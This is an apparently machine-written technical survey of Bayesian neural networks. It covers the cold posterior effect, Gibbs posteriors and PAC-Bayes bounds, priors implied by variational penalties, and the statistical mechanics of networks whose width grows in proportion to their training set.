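*The cold posterior effect indicates underfitting*, a 2024 paper by Yijie Zhang and colleagues that forms a chapter of *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024), proves that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if the posterior at T = 1 underfits. Part of the logic is simple. Write β = 1/T and temper only the likelihood. Differentiating the average training loss over the posterior gives

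d E[L]/dβ = −Var(L)

so cooling always lowers the average training loss. If it also lowers the test loss, then the posterior at T = 1 was fitting both sets of data less well than it could. The theorem leaves open whether the prior, the labels or augmentation caused the underfitting.

Most users cannot afford long sampling runs and approximate the posterior instead, which adds another possible cause. The cheapest common approximation, mean-field variational inference, gives every weight its own independent Gaussian. The earlier regression with one training point, inputs (1, 2) and unit noise and prior variances shows what this does:

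| | Exact posterior | Mean-field approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the first weight | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Variance of the second weight | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Variance of the output at (1, 2) | 0.83 | 1.30 |
| Variance of the output at (2, −1) | 5.00 | 2.20 |

The approximation underestimates the uncertainty in the weights but overestimates it in the output at the training point, because independent weights cannot compensate for each other's errors. Cooling to T = 0.64 corrects the output uncertainty there but worsens the underestimate at (2, −1). James Odgers and colleagues showed in 2026 that mean-field inference can have this combination of errors in general, and that cooling partly corrects it.

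Cheng and colleagues compared seven approximate inference methods on three image datasets without data augmentation, using Gaussian, Laplace, Student's t and Cauchy priors and temperatures from 1 down to 10⁻⁷. The results depended little on the prior and much more on the method. Mean-field methods showed a pronounced cold posterior effect. Methods that train an ensemble of networks and push them apart were less sensitive to temperature, especially when they pushed apart the networks' weights rather than their outputs.

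This is compatible with the result for heavy-tailed priors in fully connected networks, because a crude approximation can hide a difference that accurate sampling would reveal. Fortuin and colleagues themselves saw little effect of the prior when they used mean-field inference. Cheng and colleagues also kept each prior's scale fixed, so their experiments compare the shapes of priors and do not address how wide a Gaussian prior should be.

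Cooling also helps outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures went with higher scores in four small video games, where a network learns the value of actions from its own play. No human labels the data, so curation cannot explain the effect there. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ng, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) notes that colder is not always better and proposes estimating the temperature from the data as if it were another model parameter.

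### Temperature as a free choice

Some statisticians do not regard T = 1 as special in the first place. Let p be the prior and q any distribution over the weights, and suppose that we want q to have a low expected loss without departing far from the prior. One way to balance the two aims is to minimise

E_q[L]/T + KL(q‖p)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the relative entropy from the maximum-entropy argument. Write the Gibbs posterior as p_T = p exp(−L/T)/Z, where Z makes it integrate to one. Substituting p = Z p_T exp(L/T) into the divergence turns the objective into

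KL(q‖p_T) − log Z

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the minimum is at q = p_T. Like the maximum-entropy argument, this one requires only a loss for which Z is finite, not a noise model.

Pier Giovanni Bissiri, Chris Holmes and Stephen Walker developed this view into a general theory of belief updating in 2016. They required that two batches of data give the same distribution whether processed together or one after the other. As in Levin, Tishby and Solla's argument, this requirement leads to an exponential of the loss.

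On this view, a cold posterior does not break any rules. However, the theory no longer determines the temperature, and in practice users choose it by performance on held-out data. This makes the prior scale harder to interpret, because a penalised fit depends only on the product λ = aT. Aitchison offers a justification for cooling but still advises users to treat a need for heavy cooling as a warning about the prior or the inference.

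### The squared penalty in an approximate posterior

The same objective gives the squared penalty a second derivation, which does not involve a posterior peak. Restrict q to Gaussians in which each weight wⱼ has mean μⱼ and variance s², and let the prior be Gaussian with variance τ². For one weight,

KL = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w)] = ½ log(τ²/s²) − ½ + E_q[w²]/2τ²

Since E_q[w²] = μ² + s², summing over p weights gives

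KL(q‖p) = ‖μ‖²/2τ² + (p/2)(s²/τ² − 1 − log(s²/τ²))

The first term is the familiar penalty, now applied to the means. The second is zero when s² = τ² and positive otherwise. For the slope of the line through three points, with T = 1, minimising over μ and s² gives μ = 0.88 and s² = 0.1, the exact posterior mean and variance. In a network, the loss term averages the loss over noisy weights, so the best means generally differ from the weights at the posterior peak.

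### A bound on test error

The divergence also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit how far the test error can exceed the training error ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"). Let r(w) be the average loss on n independent training examples and R(w) the expected loss on new ones, with each example's loss between 0 and 1. In a bound due to Olivier Catoni, if the prior and T are fixed before seeing the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ every distribution q satisfies

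E_q[R] ≤ E_q[r] + (T/n)[KL(q‖p) + log(1/δ)] + 1/(8T)

The proof starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which, for any fixed weights, bounds the average of exp((n/T)(R − r)) over possible training sets by exp(n/8T²). Averaging over the prior and applying Markov's inequality then gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ. The identity from the previous derivation, with L/T replaced by −(n/T)(R − r), extends this bound to every q at once.

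For fixed T, the Gibbs posterior for the summed loss nr minimises the right-hand side. When q and the prior are Gaussian, the bound contains the term T‖μ‖²/(2nτ²), so a wider prior penalises large weights less. But the logarithm in the divergence grows with τ² if s² is fixed. The best prior variance is (‖μ‖² + ps²)/p, the mean squared weight under q. A user can choose among 100 prior variances after seeing the data by adding log 100, about 4.6, to the bracket.

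Suppose n = 50,000, ‖μ‖² = 1,000, τ² = s² = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The divergence is then 5,000, and at T = 1 the bound exceeds the average training loss by 0.10 + 0.125, or about 0.23. At T = 0.1 it exceeds it by 1.26, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. The bound is smallest at T = 1.12. In general, the minimum lies below T = 1 only if the bracket exceeds n/8, and the bound then exceeds the average training loss by at least 0.25. The bound therefore cannot justify the very low temperatures in the experiments, though its temperature applies to a bounded loss and is not directly comparable to one for cross-entropy.

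Another limitation is that the bound concerns the average loss of single draws, whereas Bayesian prediction averages the draws' probabilities before computing the loss. With cross-entropy, averaging first never raises the loss and lowers it when the draws disagree. Wenzel and colleagues cite Andrés Masegosa's work on tighter bounds that decrease as the draws disagree more. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) instead derived a bound that depends on temperature in a simple way, for networks approximated as linear in their weights, to help explain the effect.

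### When a penalty on a distribution has a prior

A user may prefer to start with a penalty on an approximate posterior and ask which prior it implies. Wolinski, Charpiat and Ollivier (2020), in *An Equivalence between Bayesian Priors and Penalties in Variational Inference*, worked out when a prior exists. Let r(μ, s²) be the penalty on a Gaussian with mean μ and variance s². If it equals KL(q‖p) up to a constant, then

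E_q[log p(w)] = −r(μ, s²) − entropy of q + constant

The left-hand side is the log prior blurred by Gaussian noise. Wolinski and colleagues remove the blur with a Fourier transform, which gives a candidate for log p. The candidate must be the same for every s², and its exponential must have a finite integral. Their theorem also covers other families of distributions that keep their shape when the mean moves. The squared penalty meets the theorem's technical conditions, but the L1 penalty does not and requires a limiting argument.

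Penalising only μ²/2τ² while training also adjusts the variances fails the first condition and corresponds to no prior, because the candidate prior changes with s². If the penalty has the form a(s²) + b(s²)μ², the only possible prior is a zero-centred Gaussian, and the penalty must be the full divergence above. If s² is fixed, many more penalties qualify, sometimes with surprising priors. For example, the penalty μ⁴ is smallest at zero, but removing the blur gives a prior proportional to exp(−w⁴ + 6s²w²), which has two peaks, at w = ±√3 s. As s goes to zero, the peaks merge and the ordinary correspondence between penalties and MAP estimates returns.

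Wolinski and colleagues also proposed a rule for predicting the penalty strength without a search. A prior should be a sensible distribution for a network's starting weights, which usually have variance 1/P in a layer where each unit has P inputs. A prior with this variance has precision P, so each weight adds ½Pw² to the summed cross-entropy. With P = 1,000 and 42,000 training images, the coefficient for the averaged loss is c = 1,000/42,000, or about 0.024.

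They tested the rule on CIFAR-10 while removing unneeded parts of the networks. With the predicted squared penalty, a small convolutional network reached 88.3% accuracy and the larger VGG19 reached 93.3%, close to the 88.0% and 93.4% from a conventional penalty with a tuned strength. But the predicted strength was about three times the best value for the small network and ten times the best value for VGG19. For some other penalties, it was 100 times too high.

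Wolinski and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods may be too cautious, or that the rule for setting initial weights ignores a layer's position in the network. Another possible explanation comes from the analysis of wide networks. A prior variance of 1/P is Neal's scaling, under which the posterior mean converges as a one-hidden-layer network widens, but the function at the posterior peak shrinks to zero. Their experiments used single networks, so a prior that is reasonable for averaging could still be too strong. Aitchison found a similar mismatch in a ResNet with no normalisation and a prior variance of 2/P. Its point estimates predicted far better when he counted the likelihood more heavily, which for a single fit is the same as weakening the penalty.

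## Networks as wide as their data sets, 2021 to 2026

The Gaussian process limit of a wide network assumes the hidden layers grow while the training set stays the same size. Many real networks have at least as many training examples as units in a layer. Physicists have therefore studied a proportional regime, in which the number of examples n and the width N grow together at a fixed ratio n/N. In fully connected networks with one output, the infinite-width kernel roughly keeps its shape in this regime, but the labels change its scale. As a result, a given change in the prior precision affects predictions less than it would at infinite width.

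### Linear networks and a random scale

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer and no activation function:

f(x) = (1/√N) Σ vⱼ (uⱼ·x)

The factor 1/√N moves Neal's scaling from the prior into the network, so the output weights vⱼ have the same prior precision a₁ at every width. For given output weights, the network's overall weight vector is a sum of Gaussian vectors. It is therefore Gaussian itself, with a variance proportional to

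(1/N) Σ vⱼ² = q/a₁

where q is an average of N squared standard Gaussian variables. The network is thus a linear regression with a Gaussian prior whose variance is random. With 1,000 units, q has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.045.

If the number of units N grows while the number of examples n stays fixed, the scale q converges to 1 regardless of the labels. But more labels provide more information about the scale. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and the labels are half as large as the prior implies at q = 1. Moving q from 1 to 0.5 lowers its log prior density by almost 100. The same move raises the log likelihood by only 2 with 10 examples, but by 222 with 1,000, so the posterior favors q = 0.5 over q = 1 only in the second case.

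Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, solved this problem for any fixed number of hidden layers L. They integrated over the weights one layer at a time, starting from the output, and found that each layer leaves behind a single number that multiplies the kernel of the layer below. At zero temperature, with equal widths, these numbers all have the same value q, which satisfies

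1 − q = (n/N)(1 − m/q^L), with m = yᵀ(K/a₁)⁻¹y/n

Here K/a₁ is the infinite-width kernel matrix, with the last-layer precision a₁ written explicitly. The quantity m is the average squared label, measured against the infinite-width prior, and is close to 1 if the labels are typical of that prior. The posterior variance of an output is q^L times its infinite-width value. The mean prediction is the same as at infinite width for any prior precision.

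When n = N, the equation gives q^L = m^(L/(L+1)). If the labels are half as large as expected, m is 0.25, and the kernel's scale falls to 0.50 with one hidden layer, 0.40 with two and 0.28 with ten. As depth increases, the scale approaches 0.25, the value that maximises the marginal likelihood. A deep linear network therefore partly adjusts the prior variance to the data, as MacKay's procedure is designed to do.

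Li and Sompolinsky call a network wide if its width N exceeds the number of training examples n, and narrow otherwise, because the two kinds respond differently to a loose prior. If the labels fit a kernel scale of 1 but the prior of a network with one hidden layer sets it to 100, the posterior scale is 51 when N = 2n and 1.96 when N = n/2. Loosening the prior further raises the wide network's posterior scale without limit, while the narrow network's never exceeds 2.

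Depth also matters less than the infinite-width theory predicts. If every weight in a network with 50 hidden layers has a prior variance of 0.9 instead of 1, the 51 layers of weights shrink the kernel to 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.005, at infinite width. If instead n = N and the labels fit a scale of 1, the posterior scale is 0.9.

Hanin and Zlokapa (2022), in *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks*, proved exact formulas for the posterior predictions and marginal likelihood of linear networks of any size that have one output and fit the labels without error. In the limit of many examples, prior scales that maximise the marginal likelihood lead to the same Gaussian predictions for every architecture. Very deep networks reach those predictions with fixed priors. If the depth L and the number of examples n are large but both much smaller than the width N, the posterior depends on L, n and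 N only through Ln/N, and it approaches the optimum as Ln/N grows.

Each hidden layer of N units adds about 2/N to the prior variance of the logarithm of the scale, so L layers add about 2L/N. The n labels determine the same logarithm with a variance of about 2/n. Dividing the first variance by the second gives Ln/N, which is 1 for ten layers of 1,000 units and 100 examples.

Hanin and Zlokapa call this perhaps the first principled Bayesian reason to prefer deep networks, but note that it applies only to linear ones. Even for linear networks, the benefit is limited, because depth changes the spread of predictions in directions that the training inputs do not cover, but not the mean prediction. A shallow regression can also get the same spread by estimating its prior variance from the data.

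### From the weight integral to a rescaled kernel

Pacelli and colleagues extended the argument to networks with one hidden layer and an activation function φ. The input weights have prior precision a₀ and the output weights have prior precision a₁. For every pair of training inputs x and x′, the matrix K now contains the average of φ(u·x)φ(u·x′) over the prior on a unit's input weights u. The calculation integrates over the weights in stages.

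For given input weights, the n outputs are jointly Gaussian, because they are linear in the output weights. Their covariance is

(1/a₁N) Σ φⱼφⱼᵀ

where the vector φⱼ lists the activations of unit j on the n examples.

Next come the input weights. Take any fixed combination c·f of the outputs. Its variance is a sum of the squares (c·φⱼ)², divided by a₁N. Each c·φⱼ is itself a sum over many examples, so Pacelli and colleagues treat it as Gaussian, with variance cᵀKc. The variance of the combination is then q cᵀKc/a₁, with the same random q as in the linear network. Averaging over q gives

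E[exp(i c·f)] = (1 + cᵀKc/(a₁N))^(−N/2)

If N grows with n fixed, the right-hand side tends to exp(−cᵀKc/2a₁), which describes the usual Gaussian process. In the proportional regime, the values of cᵀKc that matter grow with N, so the two expressions differ.

The labels enter last. For a given q, they are Gaussian with covariance TI + qK/a₁, where T is the temperature. Multiply their density by the prior density of q, take the logarithm and multiply by −2/N. Apart from constants and terms that vanish as N grows, the result is

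S(q) = q − log q + (1/N) log det(TI + qK/a₁) + (1/N) yᵀ(TI + qK/a₁)⁻¹y

Physicists call S the effective action. (Pacelli and colleagues write it with a second variable, which can be eliminated.) The first two terms of S come from the prior on q. The other two are the negative log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process with kernel qK/a₁, multiplied by 2/N. The posterior density of q is proportional to exp(−NS/2), so it concentrates at the value of q that minimises S, which we call Q. We can therefore minimise S over the single number q instead of integrating over all the weights.

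At zero temperature, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q² + (n/N − 1)Q − (n/N)m = 0

with the positive solution

Q = ½[1 − n/N + √((1 − n/N)² + 4(n/N)m)]

This is Li and Sompolinsky's equation with L = 1. If n/N goes to zero, Q goes to 1 and the infinite-width kernel returns.

When n = N, the solution is Q = √m. Suppose also that yᵀK⁻¹y/n = 1, so that m = a₁ and Q = √a₁. The kernel's scale is then Q/a₁ = 1/√a₁, which equals 1, 0.5 and 0.1 for a₁ = 1, 4 and 100. At infinite width, the corresponding scales would be 1, 0.25 and 0.01. The labels in this example fit a scale of 1, the prior sets it to 1/a₁, and the posterior scale is the geometric mean of the two.

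The weak point of the derivation is the assumption that c·φⱼ is Gaussian. It cannot hold for every c, since a combination that involves a single example is just that example's activation. Pacelli and colleagues assume that such exceptions contribute little, and rely on the Breuer-Major central limit theorems for the rest. For common activation functions, these theorems guarantee a Gaussian only if n grows no faster than the square root of the input dimension. Pacelli and colleagues consider this requirement stricter than necessary, because direct calculations for linear and quadratic activations do not need it. They conjecture that the formula for one hidden layer is exact in the limit, but have no proof.

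### A test for when finite width helps

The expression (1 + cᵀKc/(a₁N))^(−N/2) has the form of a Student's t density in the coefficients c, not in the outputs. The outputs are Gaussian with a variance that follows a gamma distribution, whereas the variance in a Student's t process follows an inverse-gamma distribution. The link to Student's t processes is therefore looser than Pacelli and colleagues suggest when they conclude that these processes replace Gaussian processes in the proportional regime.

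Both are Gaussian processes with an unknown overall scale, so they respond to data in similar ways. For a Student's t process with N degrees of freedom, where N is large, the labels multiply the posterior variance by

(N + nm)/(N + n)

When n = N and m = 4, this factor is 2.5, while the network's factor, Q, is 2. When m = 0.25, this factor is 0.625 and Q is 0.5. Each factor is below 1 exactly when m is below 1.

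This gives a simple test. At zero temperature the mean prediction does not depend on width, so a finite network has a lower average error than an infinite one if Q is below 1, which means that

yᵀ(K/a₁)⁻¹y/n < 1

One can compute the left-hand side from the training set before training a network. Li and Sompolinsky had found the same criterion for linear networks. The criterion correctly predicted whether the error would rise or fall with width in Pacelli and colleagues' experiments on two-class problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

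The result of the test depends on the prior as well as on the data and the architecture. The left-hand side is proportional to a₁, so a larger precision can make wide networks do better on a problem that would otherwise favor narrow ones. Depth can have the same effect. With ReLU units and a precision of 1, the kernel halves at every layer, which increases m. In a test with 100 examples and n/N = 0.1, finite networks could outperform infinite ones only on MNIST, and only with fewer than three hidden layers.

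### What a larger last-layer precision improves

In the zero-temperature formulas for one hidden layer, raising a₁ leaves the mean prediction unchanged but lowers the posterior variance, which is proportional to Q/a₁ and adds to the error of a single sampled network. This explains the earlier prediction by Pacelli and colleagues that raising a₁ always reduces the test error.

The table continues the example with n = N and yᵀK⁻¹y/n = 1. At the test input, the mean prediction is off by 0.2, and the posterior variance is 0.09 when the kernel's scale is 1.

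| a₁ | Kernel scale, n = N | Kernel scale, infinite width | Error of one sampled network, n = N | Error of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.130 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.085 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.049 | 0.04 |

Increasing a₁ does not improve the average of many sampled networks, and it makes the margin of error unrealistically small. At a₁ = 100, the posterior standard deviation is 0.09, less than half the actual error of 0.2. In this theory, the marginal likelihood is highest where m = 1 at any width, which here means a precision of a₁ = 1.

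At positive temperature, a₁ also affects the mean. Let k be the vector of kernel values between a test input and the training inputs. The mean prediction is

kᵀ(K + (Ta₁/Q)I)⁻¹y

which is kernel ridge regression with penalty Ta₁/Q. The numerator is the penalty strength λ on the output weights, so a finite network applies its nominal penalty divided by Q. A large enough a₁ must eventually make the network underfit. To see this, set T = 0.1 and n = N, and let every eigenvalue of K and the mean squared label be 1. Minimising the effective action numerically gives:

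| a₁ | Q | Ridge term Ta₁/Q | Share of each label fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 0.23 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 2.35 | 4.3 | 0.19 |

This example is harsher than real data. Images resemble each other, so their kernels have a few eigenvalues much larger than 1, and a ridge term of 4 only slightly shrinks the fit to labels that align with the corresponding eigenvectors. Even so, "always" can be true only at zero temperature or over a limited range of a₁.

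### Sampled networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

*Predictive power of a Bayesian effective action* (Baglioni, Pacelli and colleagues, 2024) compared the theory with networks sampled by Langevin dynamics. The networks had one hidden layer and used the error function, an S-shaped curve, as their activation. The data were again MNIST digits and greyscale CIFAR-10 images. The predicted test errors agreed closely with the sampled ones across temperatures, widths and data set sizes. They deviated slightly in the narrowest networks, as expected, because the theory assumes large N.

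At a temperature of 0.1, raising a₁ lowered the test error at all three widths tested, and the differences between widths gradually disappeared. This extends the zero-temperature prediction to a case where a₁ also changes the mean. The best temperature differed between the data sets. Cooling always helped on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the error curves for T = 0.03 and T = 0.1 crossed as the width changed, so fitting the training labels more closely was not always better.

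They then varied the precisions of both layers, a₀ and a₁, with n = N = 1,000, and calculated the expected share of sampled networks that classify a test image correctly. On MNIST, raising either precision improved this accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a larger a₁ was always better, but the best a₀ lay between 0 and 1, most clearly at T = 0.1. They derived this intermediate optimum from the theory and didn't check it by sampling networks.

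In the theory, the layers differ because the output precision a₁ rescales the whole kernel, while the input precision a₀ acts inside the activation function and changes the kernel's shape. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.5, each with squared length equal to the input dimension, the error-function kernel has a correlation of 0.50 when a₀ is 100, 0.47 when it is 1 and 0.35 when it is 0.01. Changing the shape changes the mean prediction, which can become better or worse. With ReLU units and no biases, the difference between the layers would vanish, because the two precisions enter the infinite-width kernel only through their product.

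The accuracy in these calculations is also for single networks. Suppose the mean output for an image with label 1 is 0.5. If the posterior standard deviation is 0.5, 84% of sampled networks classify the image correctly, and if it is 0.25, 98% do. Their average output has the right sign in both cases.

### The Wishart approximation for deeper networks

With several nonlinear layers, the random kernel of one layer passes through the activation function of the next, so the single-layer calculation no longer applies directly. Pacelli and colleagues proposed an extension, but it treats certain sums as Gaussian at every layer and ignores correlations between units. In 2026, Baglioni and colleagues proposed a simpler approximation called the equivalent Wishart ansatz.

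A Wishart matrix is a sum of products ggᵀ over independent Gaussian vectors g, like an unnormalised sample covariance. In a linear network, each layer's kernel has exactly this distribution, given the layer below. For any fixed vector c, the ratio of cᵀRc to its average, where R is the random matrix, then follows the distribution of q. The approximation treats a nonlinear network's kernels as if they fluctuated in the same way around their infinite-width values. Every layer contributes an independent factor, so the output covariance is

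q₁q₂…q_L × (infinite-width kernel)

and the effective action has a term qₗ − log qₗ for each layer. At zero temperature, with equal widths, minimising it leads back to Li and Sompolinsky's equation, with the nonlinear network's own kernel in m.

Baglioni and colleagues tested this on networks with 200 units per layer and up to about ten hidden layers, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and random Gaussian inputs. They scored the theory by the fraction of the finite-width effect it explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the theory's squared relative error to that of the infinite-width prediction.

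| Activation | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Error function | 0.990 | 0.953 |
| ReLU | 0.978 | 0.970 |

These scores depend partly on how poor the infinite-width prediction is. If it were off by 50%, a score of 0.95 would still allow a typical error of 11%. But the theory also reproduced a qualitative effect that first-order corrections to infinite width cannot. On random inputs, the test error of ReLU networks was on one side of the infinite-width curve when the networks were shallow and on the other when they were deep.

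The approximation failed in two ways when both depth and n/N were large. On random inputs with n/N = 2.5, its errors grew gradually beyond about three layers. With the error function, the predicted test error was off by at most 5–8%.

The second failure occurred in ReLU networks trained on CIFAR-10 with n/N = 2.5 and T = 0.01. The sampled networks followed the theory up to five hidden layers. From six layers on, the training and test errors stayed at the predicted values for a long time, then suddenly dropped well below them and did not return. Four sampling algorithms gave the same result, and the drop became more pronounced as N and n grew together. With some algorithms, the plateau lasted millions of updates. Anyone who stopped sampling before the drop would have concluded that the theory was right, so close agreement in other deep networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Baglioni and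 colleagues know of no mechanism that explains the drop.

With more than one output, the labels can change more than the scale of the kernel. For ten classes, Q becomes a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 independent entries. On FashionMNIST with 500 examples and 250 units per layer, the predicted squared error on test images stayed within 5% of the sampled value. With cross-entropy loss, going from one hidden layer to five raised training accuracy from 93% to over 99% and lowered test accuracy from 75% to 73.5%, and the theory reproduced both trends.

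Convolutional networks also have a matrix of scales, because a filter's output at one position in the image can matter more than its output at another. The labels can therefore change the kernel's shape, which changes the mean prediction. Baglioni and colleagues confirmed this on individual FashionMNIST images. In two-class problems, using fewer channels (the convolutional counterpart of width) lowered the training error but raised the test error. In a ten-class problem, test accuracy had a shallow maximum at an intermediate number of channels. The theory reproduced these trends, although in the ten-class problem it often overestimated how far the mean class scores moved.

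Baglioni and colleagues also compared the standard output scaling with mean-field scaling, which divides the output by a further √N. Theorists favour mean-field scaling because it makes hidden layers adapt strongly to the data even at infinite width. In the prior, the extra division is equivalent to multiplying the last-layer precision by N. Baglioni and colleagues also divided the temperature by N to keep the balance between prior and data.

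Mean-field scaling substantially reduced the test error of ReLU networks with four hidden layers trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Almost all of the reduction came from lower variance, and the mean predictions were about as accurate as before. This is again the effect of a larger a₁. With 4,000 units, mean-field scaling divides the kernel by 4,000, and the labels multiply it by only about 240.

When Baglioni and colleagues sorted the training images by class, the similarities between last-layer activations formed clear blocks, showing that the hidden layers had learned the classes. The theory's rescaled kernel lacks these blocks. In deep linear networks, however, rescaling the output kernel is equivalent to adding a term built from the labels to each hidden layer's kernel. Visible feature learning in a hidden layer therefore does not imply a better mean prediction. Baglioni and colleagues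 leave open whether the mean predictions would differ more on other tasks.

### Labels from a teacher network

In all these experiments, nobody knew whether the prior suited the data. Teacher–student problems remove this uncertainty by generating the labels from a network with known random weights.

Suppose the teacher is so wide that its outputs follow the Gaussian process with kernel K/a₁, and the student has the same priors. Then yᵀ(K/a₁)⁻¹y is a sum of n squared standard Gaussians, so m is close to 1. The zero-temperature solution is then Q = 1 for every ratio n/N, so a student of any width makes the same predictions as an infinitely wide one.

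In the matched case, the true function and a random draw from the posterior are independent draws from the same distribution. If that distribution has variance V at a test input, the expected squared error is V for the posterior mean and 2V for a single draw. At zero temperature, raising a₁ without limit removes the spread without changing the mean, so the error of a single draw falls from 2V to V even though the original a₁ describes the teacher perfectly. With label noise, where T is the noise variance, raising a₁ would also shrink the mean too much and make the averaged prediction worse.

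If a mismatched prior has several scales, the labels may correct them separately. Zhang and Sompolinsky (2024), in *When Narrower Is Better*, studied linear networks that sum the outputs of parallel branches. Each branch processes the input differently and has its own kernel scale. They proved that at zero temperature, as the teacher's width and the ratio n/N go to infinity, the equations for these scales have a solution in which every student branch matches the corresponding teacher branch, whatever the student's prior variance. When n is much larger than N, the prior terms in the effective action become negligible, leaving only the marginal likelihood, as in MacKay's method with separate scales for groups of weights.

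In sampling experiments, two-branch students with 4 units per branch recovered the sizes of the teacher's output weights. With 1,024 units per branch, both branches stayed near their prior values. The error of the mean prediction rose with width in these experiments and on Cora, a standard graph data set. But when the prior variance was small, the posterior variance fell with width, so the narrowest network did not always have the lowest total error.

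In *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023), Hugo Cui, Florent Krzakala and Lenka Zdeborová calculated the lowest test error that any algorithm can achieve when learning from a deep nonlinear teacher network, and compared it with the errors of simple penalised fits. They assumed that the input dimension, the network widths and the number of examples all grow in proportion. Their result rests on a conjecture that the outputs of deep networks have Gaussian statistics, whether the weights come from the prior or the posterior.

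In 2025, Francesco Camilli, Jean Barbier and two co-authors proved a related result for students whose prior matches a random deep teacher. They replaced the layers one at a time and reduced the network to a linear model. Baglioni and colleagues report that the resulting error bound is of order L/√N for L layers of N units. For ten layers of 200 units, this is 0.7, so the bound gives little assurance about networks of the size that Baglioni's group sampled. It also applies only to data from matched teachers, not to real images.

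If the student reduced to a linear model, it would learn only the linear part of the teacher, and the rest would act as additional label noise. Ridge regression would then be enough, provided that λ accounts for this noise, as it must when a linear model omits relevant features.

A hidden layer has about N² weights, far more than the number of examples when n is proportional to N. Baglioni and colleagues cite other teacher–student studies indicating that the number of examples must grow as N² before a student's units begin to match those of its teacher. They suggest that pretraining for some vision and language models may be closer to that regime, where a rescaled kernel would no longer be an adequate description.
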